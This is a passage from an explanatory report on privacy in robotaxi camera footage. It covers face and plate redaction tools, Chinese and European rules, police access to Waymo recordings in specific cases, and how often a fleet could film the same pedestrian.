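The low face scores make some rival tools look worse than they are. PP4AV's labellers drew boxes around the whole head, while most face detectors mark only the face, so a tool can find a face and still cover less than 80% of the box. Buettner and colleagues enlarged every tool's blurred regions to compensate, but this did not fully correct for the mismatch. Deface at least partly covered 84.8% of the faces, yet protected only 15.9%. On the researchers' own recordings, where labellers boxed faces differently, deface protected 96.6% of faces and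 FM-Anonymize 97.1%. FM-Anonymize had a clearer advantage on plates, protecting 93.4% against 73.0% for UrbanAnonymizer, which missed most plates less than 16 pixels high.

FM-Anonymize made about two false face detections per image on PP4AV, while UrbanAnonymizer made about fourteen. Buettner and colleagues rank the tools by recall because a false detection only blurs a few pixels, whereas nobody can undo the exposure of a missed face. But about fourteen needlessly blurred patches per image would be a real drawback for a company that wants to train on the images.

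*Blurred Lines* (Vinod and Arnaboldi, 2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy for a blurring framework tested on an industrial partner's video and already adapted for use in industry. PP4AV gives a reason to be careful with such figures, since detectors that do well on one image collection often do worse on another.

A recall of 97.8% may also overstate the protection, because it counts faces in single images and a pedestrian appears in many. Suppose a car films the woman in 50 frames, and each frame has an independent 2.2% chance of a miss. The chance of at least one clear picture is 1 − 0.978^50, or about 67%. Most of the 80 misses were harmless, however, since 58 faces were under the 8-pixel limit, 12 were turned away from the camera, and three were errors in PP4AV's own labels. The remaining seven are 0.2% of all the faces, and the same calculation with that rate gives about 9%. Neither figure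 is a prediction, because misses cluster on particular people, such as someone half hidden behind a van. FM-Anonymize looks for faces in each image separately. Buettner and colleagues plan to add tracking, which could use the frames where the software finds a person to cover that person in the frames where it does not.

### Why the best software does not run in the car

FM-Anonymize takes about 3 seconds to redact one frame on an RTX 4090, a powerful Nvidia desktop graphics card. Waymo's Jaguar has 29 cameras. Assuming each records ten frames a second, the car would produce 290 frames a second, and redacting them live would take 290 × 3 = 870 cards. At about 450 watts each, the cards would draw some 390 kilowatts and empty the car's 90-kilowatt-hour battery in about 14 minutes. Painting artificial heads adds 4 seconds a frame, which would raise the number of cards to 2,030. Waymo's newer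 system has 13 cameras and would need 390 cards if each frame took 3 seconds to redact, but it would probably need more because each image is much larger.

This calculation shows how far the best published results are from what a car can do on the road, though Buettner and colleagues built their system to process stored recordings. Liu and colleagues, who want redaction before upload, also ran their experiments outside a vehicle, on two desktop graphics cards.

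Smaller detectors are faster, but they miss small faces. A single chip handling 290 frames a second has about 3.4 milliseconds for each. The smallest detectors in the YOLO family, which find objects in one pass over an image, can work at roughly that speed if the image is first reduced to about 640 pixels across. That would shrink a face 20 pixels wide in a 2,200-pixel frame to less than 6 pixels. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection of driving clips, uses YOLO detectors to blur faces and plates. When the detector is unsure, its software can blur a larger area based on the whole person or vehicle. In principle a self-driving car could do something similar with very little extra computation, because it already locates every pedestrian and vehicle in order to drive.

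Engineers can also train a small detector to reproduce a slow one's output on many recordings, a method called distillation. The Autoware tool already does this, and Buettner and colleagues plan to do it with theirs. Trinh and colleagues found that a model trained on driving images, including some labelled by software, beat stronger general-purpose detectors.

The car could also redact only the clips it will keep. A 30-second clip from 29 cameras, at ten frames a second, contains 8,700 frames. FM-Anonymize would need about seven and a quarter hours to redact it on one card, perhaps while the car was charging. A detector that took 20 milliseconds a frame would finish in about three minutes. But the car would have to choose the clips itself, as Tesla's cars do. Waymo evaluates its logs in the cloud, so it would have to move at least part of that work into the car. Unredacted footage would also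 stay in the car until it was processed, and anyone who stole or seized the vehicle could get access to it.

Redaction at the depot removes the car's limits on power and space. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car generates about 1.4 terabytes an hour, or more than 3 gigabits a second, which is too much to send reliably over a mobile network. A company that wants complete logs may therefore have to collect them when the car returns, and a server at the depot could redact them before they went any further. But if a car drove for 12 hours a day and the company kept 1% of the footage, FM-Anonymize would occupy more than four cards around the clock for that one car. Unredacted footage would also leave the car, so bystanders would depend on the company to delete the originals from the depot.

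In a fourth arrangement, the company keeps two versions of the same recording: a redacted copy for engineers and an encrypted original that staff can open only in defined circumstances, such as after a crash. This answers the complaint that redaction destroys evidence, and it lets engineers check a suspicious label against the real image. But it weakens the original case for redaction, because a company that still has the clear footage can lose it or have to hand it over, and the protection then depends largely on who holds the key.

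In *Privacy-Preserving in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through Vision to Text Transformation*, Rezaei, Sookhak and Patooghy (2025) replace images with written descriptions, because people can still be tracked by their clothing after software blurs their faces. They designed the system for roadside cameras that detect traffic violations. A description may be enough to report that a driver was holding a phone, but it would not train a car's vision system to detect pedestrians in the rain.

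### China's rules for footage that leaves the car

China requires companies to anonymise some footage sent out of the car. Its provisions on automotive data took effect on 1 October 2021, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021) lists them as valid. *China's Car Privacy and Security Regulation is Effective on October 1, 2021* (2021), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sets out what each article requires. Article 6 encourages companies to process data inside the vehicle unless they need to send it out, and to remove identifying details whenever possible. Under Article 8, a company must anonymise the data if it has to record people outside the car for driving safety, cannot get their consent and sends the data out of the vehicle. It can do this by deleting the images that identify people or altering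 the faces in them.

This duty applies only once footage leaves the car, so it does not restrict what the cameras capture while the car is driving. The provisions also treat outside video that shows faces or plates as "important data", a category meant to protect national security and the public interest as well as individuals. Companies that handle important data must store it in China, assess the risks and report to the authorities every year, so redaction saves them some paperwork.

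A later Chinese draft guide, from January 2023, defined how companies must redact faces and plates, according to a summary by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards. A company could delete those areas or replace them with images that nobody could restore or link to the person. White fill would meet that definition, but a light blur might not. China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted the guide in March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guidelines*.

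In August 2024 a Chinese national standard, GB/T 44464-2024, added tests for vehicles. The standard, *General requirements of vehicle data* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), caps false detections at 10% and requires that nobody can recognise a redacted face or plate. It is a recommended standard (SESEC, *China Releases General Requirements for Vehicle Data*), so it does not bind companies as the 2021 provisions do.

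The standard exempts many faces and plates. According to *行稳致远* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, a company need only redact a face if its box measures at least 32 pixels on the shorter side, more than half of the face is visible, and the eyes, nose or mouth are clear. Plates need redacting only if they measure at least 16 pixels and every character is legible. The definitions translated in Code of China's *General requirements of vehicle data* (2024) also leave out temporary paper plates. With the same assumed lens as before, a face 16 centimetres wide falls below 32 pixels at 7.5 metres, so the car could send out the woman's face uncovered if she were across an ordinary street. A colleague who knew her coat might still recognise her at that size, though a stranger might struggle to.

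*Requirements of data security for intelligent and connected vehicles* (2026), a draft published in March for an industry association in Hubei province, describes how an inspector might test a car. The software would have to detect at least 90% of the faces and plates that qualify. A test would include at least 500 images and 200 redacted faces. Faces on billboards or in reflections would not count. Any face or plate less than half covered would be a miss, a more lenient standard than the 80% coverage that Buettner and colleagues require. To compensate, two recognition programs would try to identify every face that passes. People would also examine a sample of 100 images. The company would have to delete its working data promptly after redaction and keep it from leaving the car, which would probably rule out uploading an encrypted original.

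Chinese export rules also give companies a reason to redact. Eight government bodies issued guidance on 30 January 2026 that treats images of a car's surroundings as "important data" once faces reach 32 pixels or plates reach 16, the same thresholds as in the standard. A company must generally pass a security assessment before sending such images abroad unless it has redacted them. The Beijing municipal government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), which lists data that need an assessment, had already set a similar rule for the city's free-trade zone. It covers street signs as well as faces and plates.

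A large archive can still be subject to control after redaction, however. Duan and colleagues report that the 2026 guidance also covers collections of more than 10 million original pictures. A car with 29 cameras, each recording ten frames a second, would pass that number in under ten hours. Blurring every face would not change the count, which suggests that the state worries at least as much about detailed images of its streets as about the people in them.

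### The European guidelines and their gap

European regulators support local processing in more general terms. EDPB (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board, treats a connected car as "terminal equipment", like a computer or smartphone, and advises companies to keep users in control of their data and to prefer processing inside the vehicle. The summary condenses the board's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021), adopted after a public consultation.

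These guidelines do little for pedestrians. FPF's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design* noted that the 2020 draft left out filming in public spaces, including by dashcams. The final version kept that exclusion because the rules on filming public places differ between member states. The board wants to keep "users" in control, but these are mainly drivers, owners and passengers. Local processing gives them power over their own data, but bystanders still have no control over a recording that stays in a stranger's car.

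To protect bystanders, European law relies on the GDPR's general duties to collect no more personal data than necessary and to build data protection into a system from the start. The board's separate guidelines on video devices (2020) mention masking and scrambling as privacy-friendly techniques but set no pixel threshold or minimum detection rate for a moving car. A European company can therefore argue that blurring footage on the server is enough, and a regulator who disagreed would have to show that redaction in the car was practical.

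## Keeping footage as evidence for police and courts

Irreversible blurring protects a pedestrian's privacy, but it would also hide the identity of a driver who hit her and fled. If no witness noted the plate, a passing robotaxi might have recorded the only clear image of the car. Investigators therefore want access to the original footage. Robotaxis also record streets that fixed cameras miss, and a detective can request footage from one company with staff to handle police requests instead of asking every shop and household.

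Footage can also clear people. In Mesa, Arizona, in 2022, a teenager said a man had tried to force her into his car as she was trying to get into a Waymo. According to The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023), a republished Bloomberg investigation, Waymo's video contradicted her account. The detective, Trisha Jackson, saw no evidence of a crime and closed the case sooner than she could have without the video.

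### From Chandler to Los Angeles

Police around Phoenix have used Waymo's recordings for about as long as the cars have been there. Jeffrey's *Robotaxis are quietly recording everything, and police are using the footage* cites a 2022 ABC report that dates the practice to 2016.

On 12 April 2019, a driver hit a 32-year-old cyclist in a bike lane in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and fled, leaving him critically injured. A home security camera recorded a damaged black Jeep Patriot but not a legible plate. Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies’ Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020) reported that Detective Brandon Ynclan then obtained a warrant for video from any Waymo van that was in a particular square mile between 6 and 6.30 that evening. He told the company to look mainly for a black Jeep Patriot.

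Two weeks later Waymo supplied a clip of a matching car passing one of its vans, but the cameras had not captured the plate. Ynclan then obtained a geofence warrant, which orders Google to list the devices in an area at a given time. Google had not responded when police suspended the investigation in November.

Ynclan's first warrant resembled a geofence warrant because it started from a place and a time instead of a suspect. It was possible only because Waymo could look up where its vans had been. But Waymo did the search itself and sent police a video of the suspect's car, so officers did not have to go through half an hour of footage of everyone else in the area.

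The San Francisco Police Department taught officers in a three-page training guide, *Autonomous Vehicle Notes*, that self-driving cars record continuously and may supply leads, and that investigators had already obtained footage "several times". It also warned them that the cars record the police in sound and video. VICE made the guide public in 2022 in *San Francisco Police Are Using Driverless Cars as Mobile Surveillance Cameras*. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told VICE that moving cameras combined with fixed ones were a greater threat than either alone.

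By mid-2023 Bloomberg's reporters had found nine warrants to Waymo in San Francisco and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and one to Cruise, a General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed. There may have been more, because judges can seal warrants. The cases included hit-and-runs, burglaries, aggravated assaults, a fatal collision and the murder of an Uber driver. John McCammon, whose flat was among those burgled, told the reporters he had mixed feelings about police seeking such footage, even to solve his own case.

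In April 2025 the Los Angeles police published a Waymo clip on YouTube to ask for help identifying a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* noted that the video still carried the label "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information". Police had obtained a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are the Newest Mass Surveillance Tool of Law Enforcement*. Jeffrey called the clip brief and grainy, and two months later could not tell what had come of the investigation. Waymo can limit what its own staff do with footage, but it cannot control who sees a recording after police have it.

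### Warrants, subpoenas and voluntary disclosure

American police can get footage from a company in three main ways, which give the people in it different amounts of protection.

A search warrant gives police access to the most data. They must persuade a judge that there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and must describe what they want to search and take. The search may still find nothing. In the Uber driver's case, Sergeant Phillip Gordon told a judge that Waymo cars in the area probably had video of the suspect's Dodge Charger, and the judge approved a warrant for hours of footage. Waymo provided video, but its cars had not filmed the Charger. Prosecutors won a murder conviction without footage of the car from Waymo.

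A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony. Prosecutors, some government agencies and the parties to a lawsuit can issue one without showing probable cause. The recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* pointed out that "court order" is a looser term, which covers both warrants and orders with a lower standard of proof. It also noted that police may not need a warrant for data on routes and passengers. Under American courts' third-party doctrine, people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they have given to a company.

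The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, restrains the government, not private companies. A company can therefore generally give police its video of a public street without a warrant or other legal demand, as a shopkeeper can. Cruise told VICE that it might share footage voluntarily if public safety was at risk.

The pedestrian in the footage usually has no say in any of this. She is unlikely to know that police have asked for it, and in practice only the company can object before handing it over. (Whether the Constitution limits long-term tracking is a separate question.)

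Waymo says it will "challenge, limit, or reject" requests that are too broad or lack a valid legal basis. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has repeated the policy, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. In 2023 the company said it tries to narrow overly broad requests and sometimes refuses to produce anything.

Waymo has given different accounts of what it requires. In 2020 a spokesperson said it asked for a warrant. By 2025, Jeffrey reported, the company said it would also accept a valid subpoena. In November 2026 it said it "generally" required a warrant or court order. Its privacy policy of August 2026 is looser than any of these, allowing Waymo to disclose personal information to comply with a "governmental request", or to protect the rights, property or safety of the company, its customers or others. Waymo could therefore relax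 its warrant requirement without changing its written policy.

Only the authorities can get a search warrant. A defendant whose alibi depends on footage from a passing Waymo would need a subpoena or a judge's order, so a company that released footage only under a warrant would help the prosecution more than the defence.

Even with a warrant, police may receive blurred footage. Waymo told Bloomberg in 2023 that it blurred faces and plates in the footage it gave to police to protect bystanders. This evidently frustrated San Francisco detectives, who mentioned Waymo's "fogging" in their warrants in two burglary cases and asked for "a true and accurate depiction of the vehicle's recordings". Before a jury can see a recording, American courts generally require evidence that it fairly represents what happened. A blurred copy can meet that standard if a witness explains the changes, but it is of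 little use for identifying a burglar.

The detectives' wording implies that they believed Waymo still had unblurred originals in 2023. That would fit one of the three explanations for the blurred faces in the yoga studio case, that the company blurred a copy for each release.

### Hit-and-runs in Phoenix

Waymo's rule causes problems when its own cars are hit. According to Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026), 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the Phoenix area between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. Per mile driven, that was 2.4 times the rate for other drivers in the county. Waymo says it may report crashes more consistently than other people do.

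Several of these cases stalled while police waited for video. In Chandler in 2023, a driver hit a Waymo carrying two passengers, one of whom photographed the fleeing car's plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for its recording, never received it and eventually let the case go inactive. In Mesa in 2024, an SUV backed into a Waymo. A company representative, citing privacy, would tell police only that the SUV was a silver Honda, and the officer closed the case at the scene. In Phoenix, a Waymo roadside specialist told an officer that the cameras "capture a lot" but that he could not access them himself.

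Police might have obtained the video with a warrant in each case, but applying for one takes time, and they may not think a dented robotaxi is worth it. The privacy argument is also weaker here than in most cases, because the driver who fled has only a weak claim to keep his plate private from the owner of the car he hit. Waymo could crop the clip to show only the plate, which would expose no other bystander.

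Critics suspect other motives. Josh Kolsrud, a former prosecutor, told Focal News that Waymo may be trying to limit its own liability. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, suggested that footage might reveal phantom braking, when a car brakes for something that isn't there. Neither offered evidence. A company also has an innocent reason to require a warrant every time, since it then doesn't have to judge which police requests deserve an exception.

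Waymo seems to have given police evidence without a warrant after a death in Tempe. At 1.21 a.m. on 14 September 2025, an 18-year-old motorcyclist and a turning Waymo car collided. A Chevrolet Camaro hit him almost immediately afterwards, and its driver fled. Waymo says it gave police the Camaro's plate, according to Particle's *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*. In *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025), Tempe Police credited video analysis and a plate, among other things, with leading detectives to the driver, but did not say whose video it was. Officers went to her home shortly after the collision, so if the plate came from Waymo, there was probably little time to get a warrant.

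If Waymo's account is right, its archive held at least one legible license plate in September 2025, so the company was not permanently blurring every plate inside the car. This does not show whether it blurs faces there.

The Tempe footage also mattered to Waymo's defence. The company says its car had its indicators on and had stopped for pedestrians when the motorcyclist hit it from behind. Waymo was surely right to hand over the plate of a driver who had left a dying man in the road. But a company that is free to volunteer footage can do so when it helps its case and insist on a warrant when it does not. The Phoenix records do not prove that Waymo does this, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing how the company handles all its requests.

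### How often police ask

There is no good count of requests for Waymo footage. Gizmodo cited Wired's finding that Waymo does not disclose how often it shares footage, or in what circumstances. Criminal Legal News says that Waymo publishes transparency reports, but the article quotes no figures from them. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in response to more than 80% of them. Neuman reported that this total covers Waymo, but Google gives no separate number for Waymo. Because Waymo describes itself as independent of Google, the total may not include warrants sent directly to Waymo.

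Samsara, which sells cameras and tracking equipment for commercial vehicles, breaks down the legal requests it receives by type. In 2025 it received five administrative subpoenas from US government agencies and provided customer data in response to three. Private litigants sent it 101 civil subpoenas and got customer data in two cases. Waymo could give a more useful account by publishing the same table, which would show how often police ask without a warrant and how often the company refuses.

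The lack of figures makes it harder to answer suspicions about police use of footage. During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, demonstrators vandalised and burned Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that police could use the recordings. Neuman found no evidence that police had done so. Gizmodo said police had used Waymo footage in protest investigations, but cited no source or specific case.

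The fear is still reasonable, because Waymo's policy would allow it to give police video of people setting fire to its cars, even without a warrant. Some of that video would probably also show peaceful marchers. If Waymo blurred only the peaceful marchers' faces, police could investigate the fires without learning who else had attended the protest.

Immigration officers can issue some subpoenas without a judge, but they need a court to enforce one against a company that refuses. Waymo would refuse such a subpoena under the strictest version of its rule, leaving the agency to go to court, but might comply under the version that accepts subpoenas. Waymo has published no figures that would show whether an immigration agency has ever asked for footage.

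### The yoga studio burglary

In January 2026, a man used a Waymo as his getaway car after stealing clothes from Hot 8 Yoga, a studio in San Francisco's Marina district. He was inside for less than three minutes, according to EVwire, and put the clothes in the boot. The studio's camera filmed the car dropping him off, waiting and leaving. Police think it was the city's first burglary of this kind. Sergeant Tim Faye said in June that he "would think it would be easier to solve in a Waymo," according to Popular Science.

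Police had three possible ways to identify him. The first was the account used to order the ride, which has to be linked to a payment card. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* reported that the warrant served in April covered everything Waymo knew about the account, but the details did not lead to a suspect. Faye said that criminals often book services with burner phones or stolen identities, according to Newswav's *Burglary suspect makes escape in self-driving Waymo*. The second was the cabin video, which Waymo had already deleted, and the third was the outside video, which it still had, but with the faces blurred. Nearly six months after the burglary, police had made no arrest.

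Privacy advocates can cite this case as one where the safeguards worked. The Miami Herald observed that, despite worry about Waymo's cars as a surveillance network, police could not use their footage to identify the thief. The same blurring would have covered anyone walking past the studio. But investigators lost evidence, and CyberGuy's *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* noted that measures meant for innocent bystanders may also make a suspect harder to identify.

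The more serious loss was the cabin video, which probably showed the thief at close range for the whole ride. It had nothing to do with protecting bystanders. The studio's recording showed that he had used a Waymo, but police did not serve a warrant until about three months later. Jalopnik's *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo* attributed the deletion to that gap. Police could have written to Waymo in January and asked it to preserve the video while they applied for a warrant, much as the Chandler police included preservation in their request in 2019. San Francisco officers sometimes go further and tow a car under a warrant so that its recordings survive, Newswav reported. (Waymo does not publish a retention period for its video, so a detective cannot know how long there is to act.)

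The blurred exterior video is a harder problem. If Waymo still had the original, a judge could order it to unblur only the face of the man loading the boot. If the car had permanently blurred the faces before uploading the video, no court could recover them. Advocates of on-vehicle redaction have to accept that some thieves will get away, and perhaps some drivers who injure people. They can fairly reply that police solved burglaries before robotaxis existed and that this investigation failed largely because the warrant came late.

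The year before, police in Los Angeles followed a Waymo that a man suspected of robbing a grocery store was using as a getaway car. They pulled it over with their emergency lights and arrested him without needing any recordings.

### When Waymo calls the police

On 6 July 2026 Waymo itself contacted the police about two 15-year-old passengers in San Mateo, south of San Francisco. Police say the teenagers were drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) described the toys as water bead guns. Waymo's software flagged the behaviour as dangerous. Mehta reported in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You* that a remote employee watching the live video then told police that someone appeared to be firing a gun from a moving vehicle. Staff sent the car to a car park, where it waited.

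Officers arrived with their guns drawn and detained the teenagers, then released them to their parents without arresting them. Jeanine Luna, a police spokesperson, told Neuman the response was "wholly appropriate" because the caller had reported a firearm and possibly drunk passengers. She also said the two had been free to leave the car before police got there. Police were waiting for the cabin video before deciding on charges.

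A phone call like this does not fit any of the three legal routes. Waymo told police what its employee had seen but, as far as is known, did not send them the video at that point. No judge assessed the evidence, and there would have been no time for that in an emergency. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the monitoring to a taxi driver watching passengers in the rear-view mirror. A driver who thought someone was shooting from the back seat would call the police, but could also turn round and look at the gun. The employee had only a camera's view. The officers had only the employee's description, and a toy gun mistaken for a real one led to an armed stop of two children. Sending a few seconds of video with the call might have prevented that.

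Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, told Neuman that riders may now wonder what prompts a call to the police. Pedestrians could wonder too, since a Waymo's outside cameras film them even if they never ride in one. The company's policy lets it use and disclose information to protect the safety of "others" and does not limit this to events inside the car. An employee who saw a fight on the pavement through the same live video could also report it.

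## Limiting collection because a fleet can track people

A single clip of a woman walking to work reveals little that her neighbours could not see, but civil-liberties groups worry about what hundreds of such clips could reveal together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that a fleet could compile records of people's commutes, visits to friends and trips to a doctor or lawyer, and that pedestrians do not suspect police can use the cars.

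Suppose an archive shows the same woman leaving a block of flats at 7.40 on eleven mornings, entering an office at 8.15, standing at a clinic door on four Tuesdays and carrying a placard one Saturday. Together, the clips suggest where she lives and works, that she may be ill and what her politics are, even though none of them is embarrassing by itself. A stranger could also use her address to find her name.

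Company rules and blurring do not remove the risk of tracking, because a company can change its rules and blurred recordings still contain the place and time. People who raise this concern therefore want companies to record or keep less. Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *More effort is needed to protect pedestrian privacy*, ask researchers to rethink how they collect images of pedestrians, because existing remedies either protect people too little or spoil the data. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), a survey of research on self-driving cars, recommends building in protection early, for example in the sensors. A car still has to see pedestrians to avoid them, so in practice the limits would apply mostly to what it stores.

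Some advocates expect the uses of footage to widen. Dave Maass of EFF told Criminal Legal News that investigating hit-and-runs "could easily expand to tracking protesters". During the June 2025 protests against immigration raids, an activist with Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposes robotaxis, called the cars "drones on the ground", according to Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*. At least six Waymo cars were damaged in Los Angeles, but it was unclear whether protesters had singled them out (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Waymo then withdrew its cars from the centre of Los Angeles, so they filmed less of what followed there.

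### How often a fleet passes the same person

The aggregation argument depends partly on how often one company's cars pass the same person. If *N* cars, averaging *v* miles an hour, are spread evenly over *L* miles of street, they drive a total of *Nv* miles each hour, so a car passes any given point *Nv*/*L* times an hour on average. If the cars arrive at random moments, the chance that none passes during *t* hours is e^(−*Nvt*/*L*), so the chance that at least one passes someone who is outside for that long is 1 − e^(−*Nvt*/*L*).

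A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars averaging 10 miles an hour over 1,000 miles of street would pass each point 800 × 10 / 1,000 = 8 times an hour. Someone outside for ten minutes would have a 1 − e^(−8/6) chance, or about 74%, of being in view of at least one car. Running day and night, this fleet would cover 1.34 million miles a week, a little over a fifth of what Waymo was driving across all its cities in late November 2026. The example is therefore large for one city but not absurd.

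At that rate the cars would film a woman who walks ten minutes each way to work on about seven of her ten walks each week. If she took 30 seconds to reach a clinic door, the chance of a car passing in that time would be only about 6%. But if she went every week for six months, the cars would probably film her three or four times as she arrived or left. A fleet is therefore better at revealing habits than at recording any one event.

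These figures cover every car that passes, whether or not the company keeps its footage. If the company kept a random 1% of its footage, the rate of recorded passes would fall from 8 an hour to 0.08, and the chance of a stored image from one ten-minute walk would fall from 74% to 1.3%. Keeping less footage would protect her far more than a modest cut in the number of cars. Even so, she would appear in the archive about seven times in a year of commuting, or more often if her route included a crossing where cars tend to brake hard.

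### What even spacing hides

Taxis do not spread evenly across streets. Suppose half the streets in the example get 15 passes an hour and the other half get one. The average is still 8 passes, but the chance of filming someone during ten minutes outside is 92% on the busy streets and 15% on the quiet ones. If people were equally likely to be on either kind, their average chance of being filmed would be 54%, compared with 74% if every street got 8 passes, because extra passes on a busy street mostly film people whom another car has already filmed.

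In *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* (2018; published in PNAS in 2019), O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues measured how uneven taxi coverage is. They studied taxi trips in nine cities, including New York, San Francisco, Vienna and Beijing, to find out how many taxis in a city would need to carry sensors for things like air pollution. They counted a street segment as covered if a taxi with a sensor drove along it at least once in a day.

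The researchers treated each segment as a bin and each drive along it as a ball dropped into that bin. If *p* is a segment's share of all drives, and the taxis together make *m* drives in a day, the chance that they miss the segment is (1 − *p*)^*m*. The fraction of the city covered is 1 minus the average of that chance over all segments. If *p* is the same for every segment, this is almost exactly the formula above. Real values of *p* vary enormously, and a simple model of taxis taking the shortest routes between popular destinations reproduced the pattern.

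MIT News' *Taking a city's pulse with moveable sensors* reports that ten taxis chosen at random covered a third of Manhattan's street segments in a day and about 30 covered half, but covering 85% took more than 1,000. If the taxis had spread out evenly, with ten covering a third, 30 would have covered about 70% and 1,000 practically everything. In cities where the researchers could follow individual vehicles, about 5% of taxis covered half of the segments that taxis ever used, but covering 80% took about 65% of taxis.

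Following people takes far more cars than photographing buildings, because the cars must return every few minutes. The Manhattan result therefore does not show that ten robotaxis could track a third of the borough. One pass a day is enough to photograph a building, but it has only about a 0.7% chance of falling within a particular ten minutes. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) cites an estimate that covering at least half of a city's map squares within any one hour would take 1,700 taxis in Beijing and 1,900 in Shanghai. In Porto, 100 taxis covered the city's area very well at certain times, but did not return often enough for some uses.

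San Francisco's taxis are a closer comparison for Waymo's. *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets* (2024) cites research finding that about 500 of them could adequately cover 90% of the city's road segments to spot free parking spaces, although coverage varied with place and time. Robotaxis may follow a different pattern because they drive empty to pick up riders and return to depots to charge, so people who live near a depot may be filmed far more than others.

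Kevin O'Keeffe pointed out that taxis favour popular areas and may underserve deprived ones. That is a drawback when taxis are used to measure pollution, but it also means that robotaxis would film residents of deprived areas less. The people a robotaxi fleet films most probably live, work or sleep rough on busy central streets.

### Plate readers, doorbells and dashcams

One objection to limiting collection is that cities are already full of cameras. Jeffrey grouped robotaxis with doorbell camera networks, automatic licence plate readers and New York's Domain Awareness System, which combines police camera feeds with other data. Chris Gilliard, a surveillance researcher, told VICE that the cars "expand existing widespread spying technologies". How much they add depends on where each kind of camera points, who controls the recordings and how easily someone can search them.

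| Network | What it covers | Who controls the recordings | How someone can search them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate readers | Vehicles passing fixed points, often on main roads | Police forces and private customers, often through one supplier | By plate or vehicle description, across many agencies |
| Doorbells | Doorsteps and the pavement in front | Individual households, often on the maker's servers | Mostly one household at a time, though makers are adding wider searches |
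| Dashcams | Wherever each owner drives | Usually the owner, on a memory card | By hand, with the owner's help |
| Robotaxi fleet | Streets in the service area, unevenly | One company | By place and time; no public evidence of searches for a person |

Plate readers are a more serious tracking system for drivers today than robotaxi fleets. Flock, the best-known American supplier, sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and police can search for a plate across other agencies' cameras as well as their own. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was concerned for her safety. Johnson (2026) reported in *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* that California's legislature had failed five times to regulate the company's cameras.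 A robotaxi fleet would add little to such a network's records of cars on main roads, but it would also record pedestrians, cyclists and many side streets.

Doorbell cameras film the same pavement every day, so they may record the habits of people on one street better than a passing car does. But each household controls its own camera, and a detective usually has to persuade many of them to share footage. That protection is weakening as manufacturers add searches that run across cameras. In 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, introduced a feature that searches footage from neighbours' cameras for lost dogs. Dashcams move around the city as robotaxis do, but most record to a memory card on which new footage replaces old. Commercial systems such as Samsara's are closer to a robotaxi fleet because they upload footage from many vehicles to one supplier.

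The main difference is that a single company controls the fleet. This saves police time, as Schneier points out in *Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels*, and lets the company use one format, one clock and one map for all its recordings, which makes them easier to combine.

There is no public evidence that any robotaxi company searches its footage for a particular bystander or tracks one across sightings. Waymo denies using face recognition. EFF could not tell how detailed companies' footage of pedestrians is or whether they run it through image recognition. But Waymo has searched its footage by place and time, as when Chandler police asked for footage of a black Jeep in 2019.

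A company might become able to search for people without intending to. Engineers need ways to find rare scenes in an enormous archive, and image-search models can use one picture of something to find more. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) tested such models after training them only on images without people, and found that they could still match pictures of the same person across cameras. The best scored 87.2% in mean average precision, which is higher when true matches rank nearer the top of the search results and 100% when they all rank first. A fleet's archive would be much harder to search than a research collection because it contains far more people who look alike. But it also includes the time and place of each recording, which would rule out most of the wrong matches.

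### What the US Constitution says about tracking

American courts long held that people have little constitutional protection for what they do in public, since anyone could watch them. Courts have weakened that rule as tracking has become cheap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had used a court order requiring less than probable cause to obtain 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone. The records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, and that police generally need a warrant for it.

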